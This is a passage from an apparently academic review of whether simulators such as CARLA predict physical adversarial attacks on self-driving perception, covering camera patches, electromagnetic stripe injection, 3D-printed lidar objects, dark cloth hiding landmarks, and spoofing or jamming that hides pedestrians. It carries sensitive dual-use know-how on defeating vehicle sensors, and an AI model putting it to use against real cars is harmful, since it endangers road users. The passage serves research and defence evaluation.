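Sharpening with a three-pixel averaging blur and $k = 0.5$ changes the pixels on either side of an edge from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.68 and 0.02, which increases the step between them from 0.50 to 0.67. This could make an attack stronger on a real camera than in CARLA. The mosaic textures found by search, for example, depended on sharp block edges.

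Compression usually removes fine detail within blocks of about 8 by 8 pixels, and often stores colour at half the resolution of brightness. A sign 10 pixels wide then has five colour samples across. CARLA leaves compression to whoever saves the images. Real tests can add too much compression when researchers film a sign and run the detector on the video afterwards, because the images the car's own software processes may not be compressed that way.

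### Adding the camera to the optimisation

An attacker can include many of these steps in EOT. Blur, gain and added noise all have simple gradients, so the optimiser can search for a pattern that survives them. It is harder to choose realistic amounts and apply the steps in the right order. Real noise enters before demosaicing, which smears it into blotches several pixels wide. Many EOT procedures instead add independent noise to each pixel of the finished image. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts independent noise to a tenth, but cuts noise in four-pixel blotches only to a fifth.

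Even with CARLA's simplified camera, a patch rendered in the simulator looks different enough from one pasted into an image that attackers have to correct for it. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, optimised patches against complete driving systems from a public CARLA competition. They recorded images in the simulator, inserted a patch with the right perspective, and used the driving model's gradient to optimise it. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches, so the team adjusted their colours during optimisation to allow for this. They also blurred the patches to match the camera's limited resolution, varied their colours at random and added Gaussian noise to the images. Then they placed each finished patch in CARLA as a texture and let the simulated car drive past.

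These corrections prepare a patch for CARLA's camera, which makes the simulated test fairer but doesn't prepare the patch for a real road. The procedure varies colour, blur and noise together, so a patch's success doesn't show which of these variations it needed. An ablation that reported the ASR with each one removed in turn would show this. The closest evidence comes from digital tests by Schack and colleagues, in which blur harmed a patch far more than a reduced palette did.

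Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the look of a real camera. In *CARLA2Real*, Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025) distinguish the appearance gap (differences in pixels) from the content gap (differences in the objects and their arrangement). Their software restyles CARLA's images at 13 frames per second to resemble real datasets such as Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities. The network also receives the engine's records of shape, material and light, which helps it keep objects intact.

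Such a filter combines camera effects with changes in materials and lighting, so it can't show what the camera alone does to a pattern. Cityscapes also contains only daylight images in good weather. Like Cosmos Transfer1, the filter may alter the attack pattern. In an earlier comparison that Pasios and Nikolaidis cite, the method behind their software removed palm trees from video game images and put unnatural lighting on cars. Training discourages changes in structure, but it may not protect an adversarial texture, which is an unusual structure. A fair test would compare the filtered pattern with the original and run a control patch through the same filter. Pasios and Nikolaidis evaluated their filter on image features and segmentation, which labels every pixel by object type, rather than on attacks.

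### Electromagnetic interference, simulated and real

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulated attack with a real one on the same images. The attacker directs an electromagnetic signal at the camera's circuits, which makes coloured strips appear across the picture without changing anything in the street. Earlier research showed that a device the size of a credit card, placed near a car's camera, can do this while the car is running.

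The strips depend on the colour filter array. The camera sends each row of raw pixels as a packet, and the interference makes some packets disappear. The software then misreads the colours of other rows, for example by treating green and blue measurements as red and green. Liao and colleagues imitate this by shifting values between rows:

- In an affected even row, the green value from the next row replaces red, and the blue value from the next row replaces green.
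- In an affected odd row, the red value from the next row replaces green, and the green value from the next row replaces blue.

Demosaicing then turns the altered values back into a picture. An evenly grey road stays grey because all its values are equal. A red sign with RGB values of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) turns green, because its red and blue values become 0.1 while its green values alternate between 0.1 and 0.8 and average 0.45. CARLA's finished images contain no raw mosaic, but Liao and colleagues also start from finished images and reconstruct the mosaic by assuming that neighbouring pixels are similar.

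For the comparison, Liao and colleagues used real attack images from an earlier project that had rephotographed 100 COCO pictures while injecting signals at three strengths. Mild attacks produced 1 to 6 strips, moderate ones 7 to 12 and severe ones 13 to 20. The researchers then added simulated strips to the same 100 pictures at the same three levels, copying the number and position of the real strips. This gave 300 real and 300 simulated images.

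They ran a dozen object detectors on both sets, including YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and transformer models such as DETR, and measured how much mAP each lost compared with clean images. In both sets, stronger attacks caused larger losses, and the pattern across detectors looked similar. The table gives p-values from a t-test, a standard check for a difference between two averages, comparing the losses from real and simulated attacks. Two of the three versions of mAP require a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 50% and 75% respectively, and the third averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

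| Overlap required | p-value, mild attack | p-value, moderate attack | p-value, severe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.876 | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| 75% | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.373 |
| Average over 50% to 95% | 0.950 | 0.704 | 0.896 |

All nine values are far above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Liao and colleagues conclude that the simulated and real images do not differ significantly and have highly consistent effects on the detectors. The first claim is correct but weaker than it sounds.

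A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. A high value can mean that the difference is tiny, or that the data are too noisy to reveal it. Suppose that simulated strips cost each of 12 detectors 0.03 more mAP on average than real ones, and that losses vary between detectors with a standard deviation of 0.10. An ordinary t-test, which treats the two sets as unrelated, compares the gap with its standard error:

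$$t = \frac{0.03}{0.10\sqrt{2/12}} \approx 0.73, \qquad p \approx 0.47$$

The gap is real by construction, yet the test finds nothing, because the variation between strong and weak detectors swamps it. A paired t-test first subtracts the real loss from the simulated loss for each detector. If those 12 differences have a standard deviation of only 0.02, then

$$t = \frac{0.03}{0.02/\sqrt{12}} \approx 5.2, \qquad p \approx 0.0003$$

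The same averages now give strong evidence of a difference. Liao and colleagues don't say which kind of t-test they used, so the simulation could have a small but consistent error despite their high p-values.

Showing that a simulation is accurate enough requires an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the largest error they will accept, such as 0.05 mAP, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the example, the ordinary test gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, which is too wide, while the paired test gives 0.02 to 0.04, which passes. A simulation can therefore be accurate enough even if its difference from reality is statistically significant, and a non-significant difference does not rule out a large error.

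Because the simulated strips copy the number and position of the real ones, the comparison only tests whether a simulated strip harms a detector about as much as a real one in the same place. To predict the danger from a transmitter of a given power, a simulation would also have to calculate how many strips appear and where. Similar average losses could also come from different mistakes. For example, real strips might make a detector miss cars, while simulated ones make it miss pedestrians. Comparing the detections image by image would show whether the mistakes match.

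Even so, few simulated attacks have been matched this closely to real ones, and the agreement in the overall trend is useful evidence. Liao and colleagues then applied the simulation to 10,000 real driving photographs and tested three models built for traffic scenes. In clear weather, severe attacks cut the mAP of one of them, YOLOP, from 0.755 to 0.255. Its score for marking the drivable road fell less, from 0.913 to 0.807. Highways were the worst setting, where YOLOP's mAP dropped from 0.742 to 0.212, compared with 0.769 to 0.307 on city streets. Each attack strength was tested on a different random share of the photographs, so a small part of these differences may come from the photographs themselves. The comparison with real interference did not cover these models or examine driving scenes as a group, so the drop itself is more credible than the exact gap between highways and cities.

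## Lidar simulation for adversarial objects and spoofed returns

A lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so a printed pattern that confuses a camera usually has little effect on it. To fool a detector that runs on lidar data, an attacker can place an oddly shaped object in the laser's path or fire extra pulses into the sensor (spoofing). Simulators calculate the effect of an object from its geometry. Simulated spoofing studies usually edit the sensor's output directly instead of modeling the sensor, based on an assumption about what an attacker could make it record.

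### From laser pulse to point cloud

Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, describe the most common kind of lidar. It sends out a pulse, and a photodiode registers the reflection a time $\Delta t$ later. The light has covered the distance twice, so

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reflection from 100 metres away takes 667 nanoseconds to return, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the distance by 15 centimetres. By firing in thousands of directions, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a list of 3D positions that usually includes the strength of each return.

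A simulator replaces each pulse with a ray and looks for the first surface in its path. Surfaces consist of triangles, and the Möller–Trumbore algorithm is a standard way to test whether a ray hits one. For a ray from position $\mathbf{o}$ in direction $\mathbf{r}$ and a triangle with corners $\mathbf{v}_0$, $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, it solves

$$\mathbf{o} + t\,\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{v}_0 + a\,(\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_0) + b\,(\mathbf{v}_2-\mathbf{v}_0)$$

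The three coordinates give three equations for the unknowns $t$, $a$ and $b$. The ray hits the triangle if $t$ is positive, $a$ and $b$ are at least zero, and $a + b$ is at most 1. If it hits several triangles, the smallest $t$ gives the distance. An attacker can use the equation to calculate how the point moves when a corner of the triangle moves. This gradient, like a rasteriser's, is useless for a ray that just misses the triangle.

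The HDL-64E, a 64-beam Velodyne lidar that several of these studies use, has a vertical beam spacing of about 0.4 degrees and, with 2,000 measurements per rotation, a horizontal spacing of 0.18 degrees. A box 50 centimetres wide and tall gets roughly 110 points at 10 metres, but only seven at 40 metres. Even at 10 metres, the rows are 7 centimetres apart, so a 5-centimetre ridge could fall between them. Both the simulated beam directions and the shape of the object therefore matter.

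### What a plain ray caster omits

In a plain ray caster, each beam is an infinitely thin line that always returns one exact distance. A real pulse widens as it travels, reaching about 9 centimetres after 30 metres if its spread is 3 milliradians. At the edge of an object, part of the pulse hits the object and the rest continues to the background. The sensor may report the stronger return, both returns or, if the two surfaces are close together, a false point between them. An adversarial object with many ridges has many edges where this can happen.

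Returns also differ in strength. For a matte surface wider than the beam, the power that reaches the sensor is

$$P = k\,\frac{\rho\cos\theta}{d^2}$$

where $k$ is a constant for the sensor, $\rho$ the albedo at the laser's wavelength and $\theta$ the angle by which the surface turns away. The sensor drops returns below some threshold, so its maximum range is proportional to the square root of $\rho\cos\theta$. Suppose a lidar can just register a surface with an albedo of 0.1 that faces it from 100 metres away. It would lose black plastic with an albedo of 0.05, turned away by 75 degrees, beyond 36 metres. A plain ray caster would keep returning points from the plastic at any distance. Gloss is even harder to predict, because a shiny surface can send most of the pulse away from the sensor or straight back to it.

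Motion also distorts a scan. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres while a lidar that rotates ten times per second completes one scan. Driving software can correct for the car's own motion more easily than for that of other vehicles. The distortion of one small object is modest, because the beam sweeps across 10 degrees in 2.8 milliseconds, and the car moves only 5.6 centimetres in that time. A simulator that casts all its rays at the same instant does not reproduce this distortion.

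These omissions can bias a test in either direction. On a real sensor, dropped returns may hide an object that the simulated detector finds, and a wide beam may blur the shape that makes an attack work in simulation.

### A printed object on a real road

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, took their beam directions from a real scan. For each recorded point $\mathbf{p}_i$, measured from the sensor, their attack, LiDAR-Adv, uses the direction

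$$\mathbf{r}_i = \frac{\mathbf{p}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{p}_i \rVert}$$

If a ray cast in the direction of a recorded point hits the simulated object, the new point replaces the recorded one behind it. Cao and colleagues argue that directions set by hand from a sensor's specifications may lack the noise and fluctuations of a real sensor. Their method keeps the real sensor's irregular directions, but it doesn't add distance errors or missing returns to the new object. It also has no rays where the original beam met open sky and recorded no point. This hardly matters for a box with road behind it, but it could remove part of an object on a car's roof.

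The attack targeted the lidar detector in Apollo 2.0, Baidu's driving software. Apollo sorts the points into grid cells and feeds a neural network features such as the number of points in each cell and their greatest height. It then groups cells into obstacles and discards any group with three points or fewer. Sorting points into cells, like assigning pixels to triangles in a rasteriser, gives no useful gradient, so the team used a smooth count that divides each point among neighbouring cells. Their first version differed from Apollo's own count, which made the attack harder to transfer to Apollo, so they switched to a closer approximation.

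In simulation, the team counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object. Across 45 combinations of position and orientation, the detector missed a 50-centimetre object in 32 cases (71%) and a 75-centimetre one in 23 (51%). For the road test, the team optimised a single object for several positions and orientations at once. The detector missed this object in 96 of 100 cases at new simulated positions up to half a metre away, and in 91 of 100 between half a metre and a metre away.

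Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed the object at full size, put it on a road and drove past with an HDL-64E on the car. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames, but detected a plain box of the same size, in the same place, in 12 of 18 frames. Size and position alone therefore can't explain the result. The box is a better control than most camera studies include, but it doesn't rule out that any lumpy shape would have escaped detection. The comparison also separates the effect of shape from that of material only if both objects had the same surface.

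The 36 frames are weaker evidence than 36 independent trials would be, because successive frames from one drive show the same object from nearly the same place. If all $n$ independent trials succeed, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 92% for $n = 36$. If the frames amount to only one trial, the bound drops to 5%. Ten separate successful drives, ideally with several prints, would raise it to 74%.

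### Ordinary vehicles in digital twins

*ADV3D* (2023), a study led by the self-driving company Waabi, changes the shape of a vehicle already in the scene instead of adding a strange object. The researchers built digital twins, editable 3D copies of real scenes, from 100 20-second lidar recordings of highway driving. In each scene, they replaced the nearest vehicle ahead and cast new lidar rays from the simulated car's position as it drove.

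To keep the shapes realistic, they converted many digital car models into 3D grids and used a few numbers to describe the main ways those grids differ. The attack adjusts only these numbers, within the range found among the original models. When the team instead moved the corners of the surface freely, shifts of up to 20 centimetres did not change detection in one test scene. Only shifts of up to a metre produced a comparable attack, and the resulting shapes no longer looked like vehicles.

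The researchers optimised the shapes twice, once with the car following its recorded path and once in a closed loop. They then tested all the shapes in a closed loop against two driving systems. System A detects vehicles as boxes, and system B predicts which parts of the road they occupy. In the table, jerk is how abruptly the car's acceleration changes.

| Shape of the vehicle ahead | A: AP | A: jerk (m/s³) | B: mAP | B: jerk (m/s³) |
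|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 0.331 | 83.1% | 0.315 |
| Optimised on the recorded path | 88.3% | 0.337 | 85.7% | 0.424 |
| Optimised in a closed loop | 80.1% | 0.401 | 78.8% | 0.431 |

Shapes optimised on the recorded path had almost no effect on system A once the car could react. For system B, shapes optimised this way made the driving nearly as jerky as the closed-loop shapes did, even though perception improved slightly. A perception score from a fixed recording would have been a poor guide to either car's behaviour.

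Optimisation may not be necessary. In one scene, the most damaging of 746 shapes in the researchers' library cut AP from 98.7% to 52.7%, while the optimised shape cut it to 50.3%. If that library shape matches a production vehicle, testing the prediction on a real road would require only the vehicle and a driver, with no 3D printing. The experiments in the main paper were all run in simulation.

### A rooftop object in four CARLA scenarios

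Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, compare rooftop objects under a common set of rules. An object on a car's roof is supposed to make the whole car disappear from the detector's output. The researchers optimised their objects on KITTI, a collection of driving recordings from Germany:

1. They selected 25,844 cars with more than ten lidar points each, reconstructed the shape of each car and placed a sphere with 162 corner points on its roof.
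2. They cast rays in the directions of the HDL-64E's top ten beams and used the Möller–Trumbore algorithm to find where these hit the sphere.
3. They added those points to the recorded scan and ran a detector on it.
4. They moved the sphere's corners to reduce the detector's confidence and the overlap between its box and the real car. A separate penalty kept the surface smooth.

Their ASR is the relative loss of mAP, $(p_o - p_a)/p_o$, where $p_o$ is the mAP without the object and $p_a$ the mAP with it. A fall in mAP from 80% to 60% therefore gives an ASR of 25%, even if the detector missed no car completely, because a predicted box that overlaps the true one by less than 70% also lowers the mAP.

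Next, the team placed the objects on a car in CARLA and ran four driving scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the car follows a vehicle, the car follows a vehicle while avoiding an obstacle, and the car overtakes one vehicle to follow another. Each scenario ran with and without added Gaussian noise, and the table lists the PointPillars detector's mAP without noise first. PhyAdv is an earlier rooftop attack. Of the two new versions, one lowers the detector's confidence score and the other lowers the raw output from which the detector calculates that score. The averages are over the four scenarios.

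| Object on the roof | Cut-in | Obstacle | Following | Overtaking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.585 / 0.660 |
| Plain sphere | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.505 / 0.363 |
| PhyAdv | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.480 / 0.323 |
| New, confidence score | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.343 / 0.223 |
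| New, raw output | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.26 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.343 / 0.210 |

Sensor noise increases the effect of putting any object on the roof but barely changes the effect of optimising its shape. Compared with a bare roof, a plain sphere lowers the average by 0.08 without noise and 0.30 with it. The raw-output version of the attack lowers it by 0.24 and 0.45, so optimising the shape accounts for 0.16 and 0.15 of the drop. Without the sphere as a control, a reader might conclude that noise strengthens the adversarial shape.

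Noise also improved detection of the unattacked car in three of the four scenarios, possibly because PointPillars was trained on real scans and performs poorly on CARLA's perfectly smooth surfaces. The amount of noise also matters, but the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.2 without a unit. If the unit is metres, the noise is several times the error of a typical rotating lidar, which is a few centimetres.

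Cheng and colleagues also simplified reflectivity, the strength of each return, which KITTI stores with every point. They set it to zero for all points because its values vary between sensors and they wanted to study shape alone. In a road test, however, the detector would receive the actual reflectivity of the printed plastic, and beams that hit dark or steep parts might not return at all.

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of the simulated objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a lidar on a second car. A figure shows the scene and the point cloud beside the CARLA version. They conclude that "simulation can serve as an effective proxy for physical feasibility". The figure supports this only in the sense that an object designed in simulation can also work in reality. They report no number of trials or success rate for the physical test, and no comparison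 with a plain sphere, although the CARLA results show how much of the effect a sphere can produce. A single success gives the same 5% lower bound on the success rate as before. With one object, the test also can't show whether CARLA ranks attacks correctly. They describe the experiment as small-scale and leave real-world tests out of their formal protocol because such tests are complex, expensive and lack standard conditions.

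### Landmarks hidden under dark cloth

A car can also use lidar to locate itself by aligning each new scan with an earlier scan or a map. This alignment, called registration, depends on distinctive features such as poles and corners. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid such features under cloth that absorbs more than 95% of the laser's infrared light. They tested the attack on KITTI recordings, in the driving software Autoware and on a real road.

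In the KITTI test, the team deleted the points in one to ten regions that a registration model relied on most. As controls, they deleted random regions and the least important ones. They excluded places an attacker couldn't reach, such as anything more than 3 metres above the ground. Of the three models tested, GeoTransformer was the most robust. Only the most aggressive settings had much effect on it, raising its average position error from 0.07 to 0.68 metres and reducing its share of accurate alignments from 94.4% to 78.9%.

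For the Autoware test, the researchers deleted six regions from scans at a crossroads, which produced errors of 0.28 metres at one point and 0.5 metres at another. GPS gradually corrected the car's position after it left the area. For the road test, they used a 16-beam lidar, far coarser than KITTI's 64 beams, and hung up real cloth. GeoTransformer's position error rose from 0.13 to 5.95 metres when they hid just one region.

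Taken at face value, the model that looked safest in simulation failed badly on the road. But the KITTI figures are averages over many pairs of scans, while the road figure comes from one pair that the researchers had chosen because it was vulnerable. Large errors were probably already present in the KITTI data. If the 0.61-metre rise in average error came entirely from the additional 15.5% of failed alignments, each of those was off by about 4 metres:

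$$\frac{0.677 - 0.068}{0.944 - 0.789} \approx 3.9$$

The coarser lidar may have contributed too. HRegNet, another of the models, was already 1.1 metres off with this sensor before the attack.

Lao and colleagues describe the effect of their attack as highly consistent in all three settings, yet they tell manufacturers, "Do not rely solely on simulation". The two statements are compatible if the warning applies to systems that pass a simulated test. An attack that works in every setting provides little evidence of how often attacks that fail in simulation would succeed on the road. GeoTransformer comes closest to being a system that passes, since hiding a few regions barely affected it on KITTI.

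Deleting points also assumes that the lidar cannot detect the cloth at all. Under the lidar equation, a sensor that can just detect a surface with an albedo of 0.1 at 100 metres can also detect one with an albedo of 0.05 at 71 metres, so a dark cloth may still return points at close range. Lao and colleagues scanned covered objects and found almost no points. This justifies the deletion for the sensor and distances they tested, but the cloth's absorption rating alone would not have been enough.

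### What simulated spoofing assumes

Cheng and colleagues consider adversarial objects a greater threat than spoofing, partly because weather and sensor noise can limit spoofing outside the laboratory. The simulated evidence on spoofing does rest on strong assumptions. A typical study takes a recorded scan $X$ and adds a set of false points $S$:

$$X' = X \cup S, \qquad |S| \le n$$

The limit $n$ and the positions allowed in $S$ stand in for the attacker's laser and aim, the weather, and the sensor's electronics. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets $n$ at 200, based on experiments with one sensor, the 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. It also assumes that the attacker can control each point's distance, height and horizontal angle. Under these rules, researchers can search without a laser for a pattern of points that a detector classifies as a car.

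Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested such assumptions on nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. They note that earlier work had considered only the VLP-16 and had assumed attack capabilities that nobody had validated. They confirmed key capabilities on the VLP-16 but found that the assumptions did not hold for the other eight sensors.

A simulation that lets the attacker place false points freely leaves out two features of some real lidars, timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting. According to a table in Guesmi and Shafique's survey, five of nine common lidars vary the moment at which they fire. An attacker who can't predict that moment can't control the distance of a false point. An unknown shift of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres, so points meant to form the shape of a car end up scattered. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor checks whether a returning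 pulse matches the one it sent.

### Measurements on moving cars

Until recently, physical spoofing tests covered distances up to 15 metres and speeds up to 5 kilometres per hour. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported tests against a car that approached at up to 60 kilometres per hour from 110 metres away. The researchers injected a false wall into the scans of a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. At 60 kilometres per hour, the wall averaged 248 points at 50 to 60 metres, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 410 within 10 metres.

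The old limit of 200 points was therefore too low for this sensor, by a factor of five at some distances. Better equipment and the VLP-32c's additional beams could both have contributed. A fixed limit also doesn't account for the fourfold variation with distance. But the result doesn't justify assuming that attackers can place points freely, because spoofing a wall requires much less precise control than spoofing the outline of a car.

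Other spoofing attacks try to make real objects disappear. In a simulation, researchers can delete an object's points, which leaves a clean gap. But real jamming floods the sensor with false pulses, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise. A detector might mistake some of that noise for an obstacle, and a defence based on detecting gaps might miss the attack.

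Sato and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian from two newer lidars. For the AT128, they used a version of jamming adapted to fingerprinting. They drove past four times at each speed. The next table gives the results at 60 kilometres per hour. The miss rates without an attack are 100% minus the reported detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: missed without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: missed without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
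|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack on the Horizon clearly worked at 10 metres and beyond, and higher speeds did not weaken it. For the AT128, the evidence is strong only beyond 30 metres. If success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no difference between 20 and 30 metres, because the detector missed the pedestrian in about half of the frames even without it. Within 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in more frames without the attack than with it. The detection rate without an attack is therefore as important a baseline here as the clean sign is in a stop-sign test.

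The measurements also show that deleting every point in a simulation is unrealistic. On the Horizon at 60 kilometres per hour, jamming removed 93% of the pedestrian's points between 10 and 20 metres, and the attack succeeded in 85% of frames. Sato and colleagues estimate that at least 95% of the points must disappear to fool the detector completely. Small errors in the simulated removal rate could therefore change the outcome, especially at close range, where the car has the least time to brake. A more realistic simulation would use removal rates measured for the specific sensor and distance, and leave random points behind.

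The team also attacked a small vehicle that Autoware was driving. When they spoofed a wall ahead of it at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for as long as the attack lasted. When they jammed its lidar at 5 kilometres per hour, it hit an inflatable car. Without the attack, it had stopped 7 metres short of the car. Both speeds were low because of limits at the test site. The experiments therefore did not test automated driving at high speed, because a human drove in the high-speed runs.

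When a spoofing attack targets a vehicle's estimate of its own position, the surroundings can matter as much as the sensor. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing attack on the positioning of a lidar-equipped robot over a long journey. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) note that conventional spoofing often fails in cities and indoor spaces, where plenty of real features help the software align its scans. They report much higher success rates there with false points that change over time. A simulated street with bare walls and few parked cars could therefore make the older attacks look more dangerous than they are in a real city. Nagata and colleagues also present a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with data from motion sensors, so a test that simulates only the lidar may miss a check that would expose the attack.

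## Perception models that are weaker on synthetic data

A simulator can run the actual victim model, so it doesn't have to approximate $M$ as it does the other links in the chain. The results can still mislead, because most perception models are trained on real photographs or laser scans, which differ from rendered input. Researchers call this mismatch between training and test data domain shift. If a detector already detects a rendered car with low confidence, almost any added sticker or object can make it miss the car, and a naive test attributes the miss entirely to the attack.

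### How low confidence inflates a success rate

A detector reports a car only if its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the scores for different images form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that lies $\mu$ above the threshold, and that a sticker lowers every score by 1. If $\Phi(\mu)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $\mu$, the detector finds a share $\Phi(\mu)$ of the cars without the sticker and $\Phi(\mu-1)$ with it, so

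$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\Phi(\mu-1)}{\Phi(\mu)}$$

| Images | $\mu$ | Found without sticker | Found with sticker | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14% |
| Simulator | 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 41% |

The sticker has the same effect on every detection score, yet its attack success rate (ASR) is nearly three times as high in the simulator. Excluding cars that the detector misses without the sticker doesn't remove this bias, because the ASR formula already excludes them. The bias comes from cars that score just above the detection threshold without the sticker.

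Pasios and Nikolaidis trained DeepLabV3, a segmentation model, on Cityscapes photographs and tested it on images from CARLA. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover. It scored 51.5% on other Cityscapes photographs, 34.7% on images of CARLA's Town01 and 28.2% on Town10HD. Part of the drop may come from different street layouts rather than from the rendering.

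Town10HD is the newer map and has better materials. Its image features are also closer to those of Cityscapes, with a similarity of 0.78 against 0.76 for Town01 in a standard ResNet-50 network. The model still did worse on Town10HD, perhaps because the scenes are harder. Models trained on each map's own images also scored lower on Town10HD. A scene that looks more real can therefore be harder for the victim model, and the only way to tell whether it is harder is to run the model on unattacked images.

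### What the control object accounts for

Suppose that a detector finds 95% of cars without any added object, 60% with a plain control object and 40% with the attack. If $d_0$, $d_c$ and $d_a$ are these three rates, the naive ASR splits into two parts:

$$\frac{d_0-d_a}{d_0} = \frac{d_0-d_c}{d_0} + \frac{d_c-d_a}{d_0}, \qquad 58\% \approx 37\% + 21\%$$

The control accounts for 37 of the 58 points, and the optimised pattern adds 21. Dividing by $d_c$ instead gives $(60-40)/60$, or 33%, which is the relative drop in detection that the pattern causes beyond the control's effect. This figure is fairer when the control already hides many cars, because the pattern then has few left to hide.

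Some or all of the 37 points may come from the object covering part of the car, which can hide a car on a real road too. Separating this effect from the simulator's requires testing the same plain object in both settings. If the object accounted for only 10 points on the road, the other 27 would come from the simulation.

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put patches on a car driving through CARLA, with a camera 20 metres behind it. They defined attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall in the number of detected vehicles. On Town04, a random patch had an ASR of 75.4% against YOLOv5, and the optimised patch had an ASR of 86.5%. Optimisation added only 11 points, although it cut the detections that remained with the random patch by 45%. Against YOLOv3, the rates were 66.8% and 83.3%.

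The control's share of the attack's effect also depends on the metric. On another map, Town03, the random patch had an ASR of 65.8% against YOLOv3 but lowered its AP only from 99.3% to 95.9%. The optimised patch had an ASR of 76.1% and lowered AP to 73.6%. The control therefore accounts for 86% of the attack's effect when measured by ASR, but 13% when measured by AP. A likely reason is that AP also counts low-confidence boxes, whereas the count of detected vehicles requires a minimum score. If so, the random patch made YOLOv3 much less confident about the car, but the model still output a box for it.

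A control also has to resemble the attack. Covering the whole car in random noise left YOLOv5's AP at 98.2% on Town04, so noise would be too weak a control for a bold camouflage. In the earlier search for mosaic textures in CARLA, random patterns with sharp blocks hid many more cars than smooth random patterns did.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, ran 23 attacks against 48 detectors in CARLA. For vehicles and pedestrians, they also rendered a clean version and a version with random noise, in the same weather, place and camera position. But their attack success rate, $1 - M_{\text{attack}}/M_{\text{clean}}$, doesn't use the noise images. Here $M$ is usually recall, the share of true objects that the detector finds. Replacing $M_{\text{clean}}$ with the value of $M$ on the noise images would at least remove the effect of noise from the attack's score.

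Domain shift can also distort a ranking of detectors. Lian and colleagues found the YOLO series and RTMDet among the hardest to fool. These detectors may resist adversarial patterns well, or they may just detect CARLA's cars with higher confidence. Comparing their scores on clean and noisy images would help distinguish the two explanations, because a detector with a small confidence margin should also miss many cars when noise is added.

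Controls matter in physical tests as well. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, stuck printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small robotic car. They had trained the detector on traffic signs pasted into pictures from the car's own camera, because ordinary sign photographs don't match that camera's distorted view. They tested three optimised patches and, as controls, plain white and black squares. At 30 centimetres, the large optimised patches lowered the detector's average confidence of 0.78 by 0.32 to 0.36, and the plain squares lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27.

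At 60 and 90 centimetres, one of the plain squares lowered the detector's confidence more than any optimised patch did, at all three patch sizes. Many of those differences were tiny, but with the large patches at 60 centimetres, the black square lowered confidence by 0.15 and the best optimised patch by 0.11. D'Urso and colleagues conclude that physical patch tests need baselines like these squares. With the large patches at close range, covering the sign explains most of the effect without any domain shift from rendering.

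### A plain sphere on real and simulated scans

Lidar tests provide the clearest sign that a simulator can exaggerate a control's effect. Cheng and colleagues optimised their rooftop objects on real KITTI scans, then also tested them on KITTI-CARLA, which contains simulated scans in a similar format. Their control was the plain sphere they started from. The table shows the relative loss of 3D mAP for four detectors trained on KITTI. The optimised object is the version that lowers the detector's raw output.

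| Detector | Sphere, KITTI | Optimised object, KITTI | Sphere, CARLA | Optimised object, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 30.7% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
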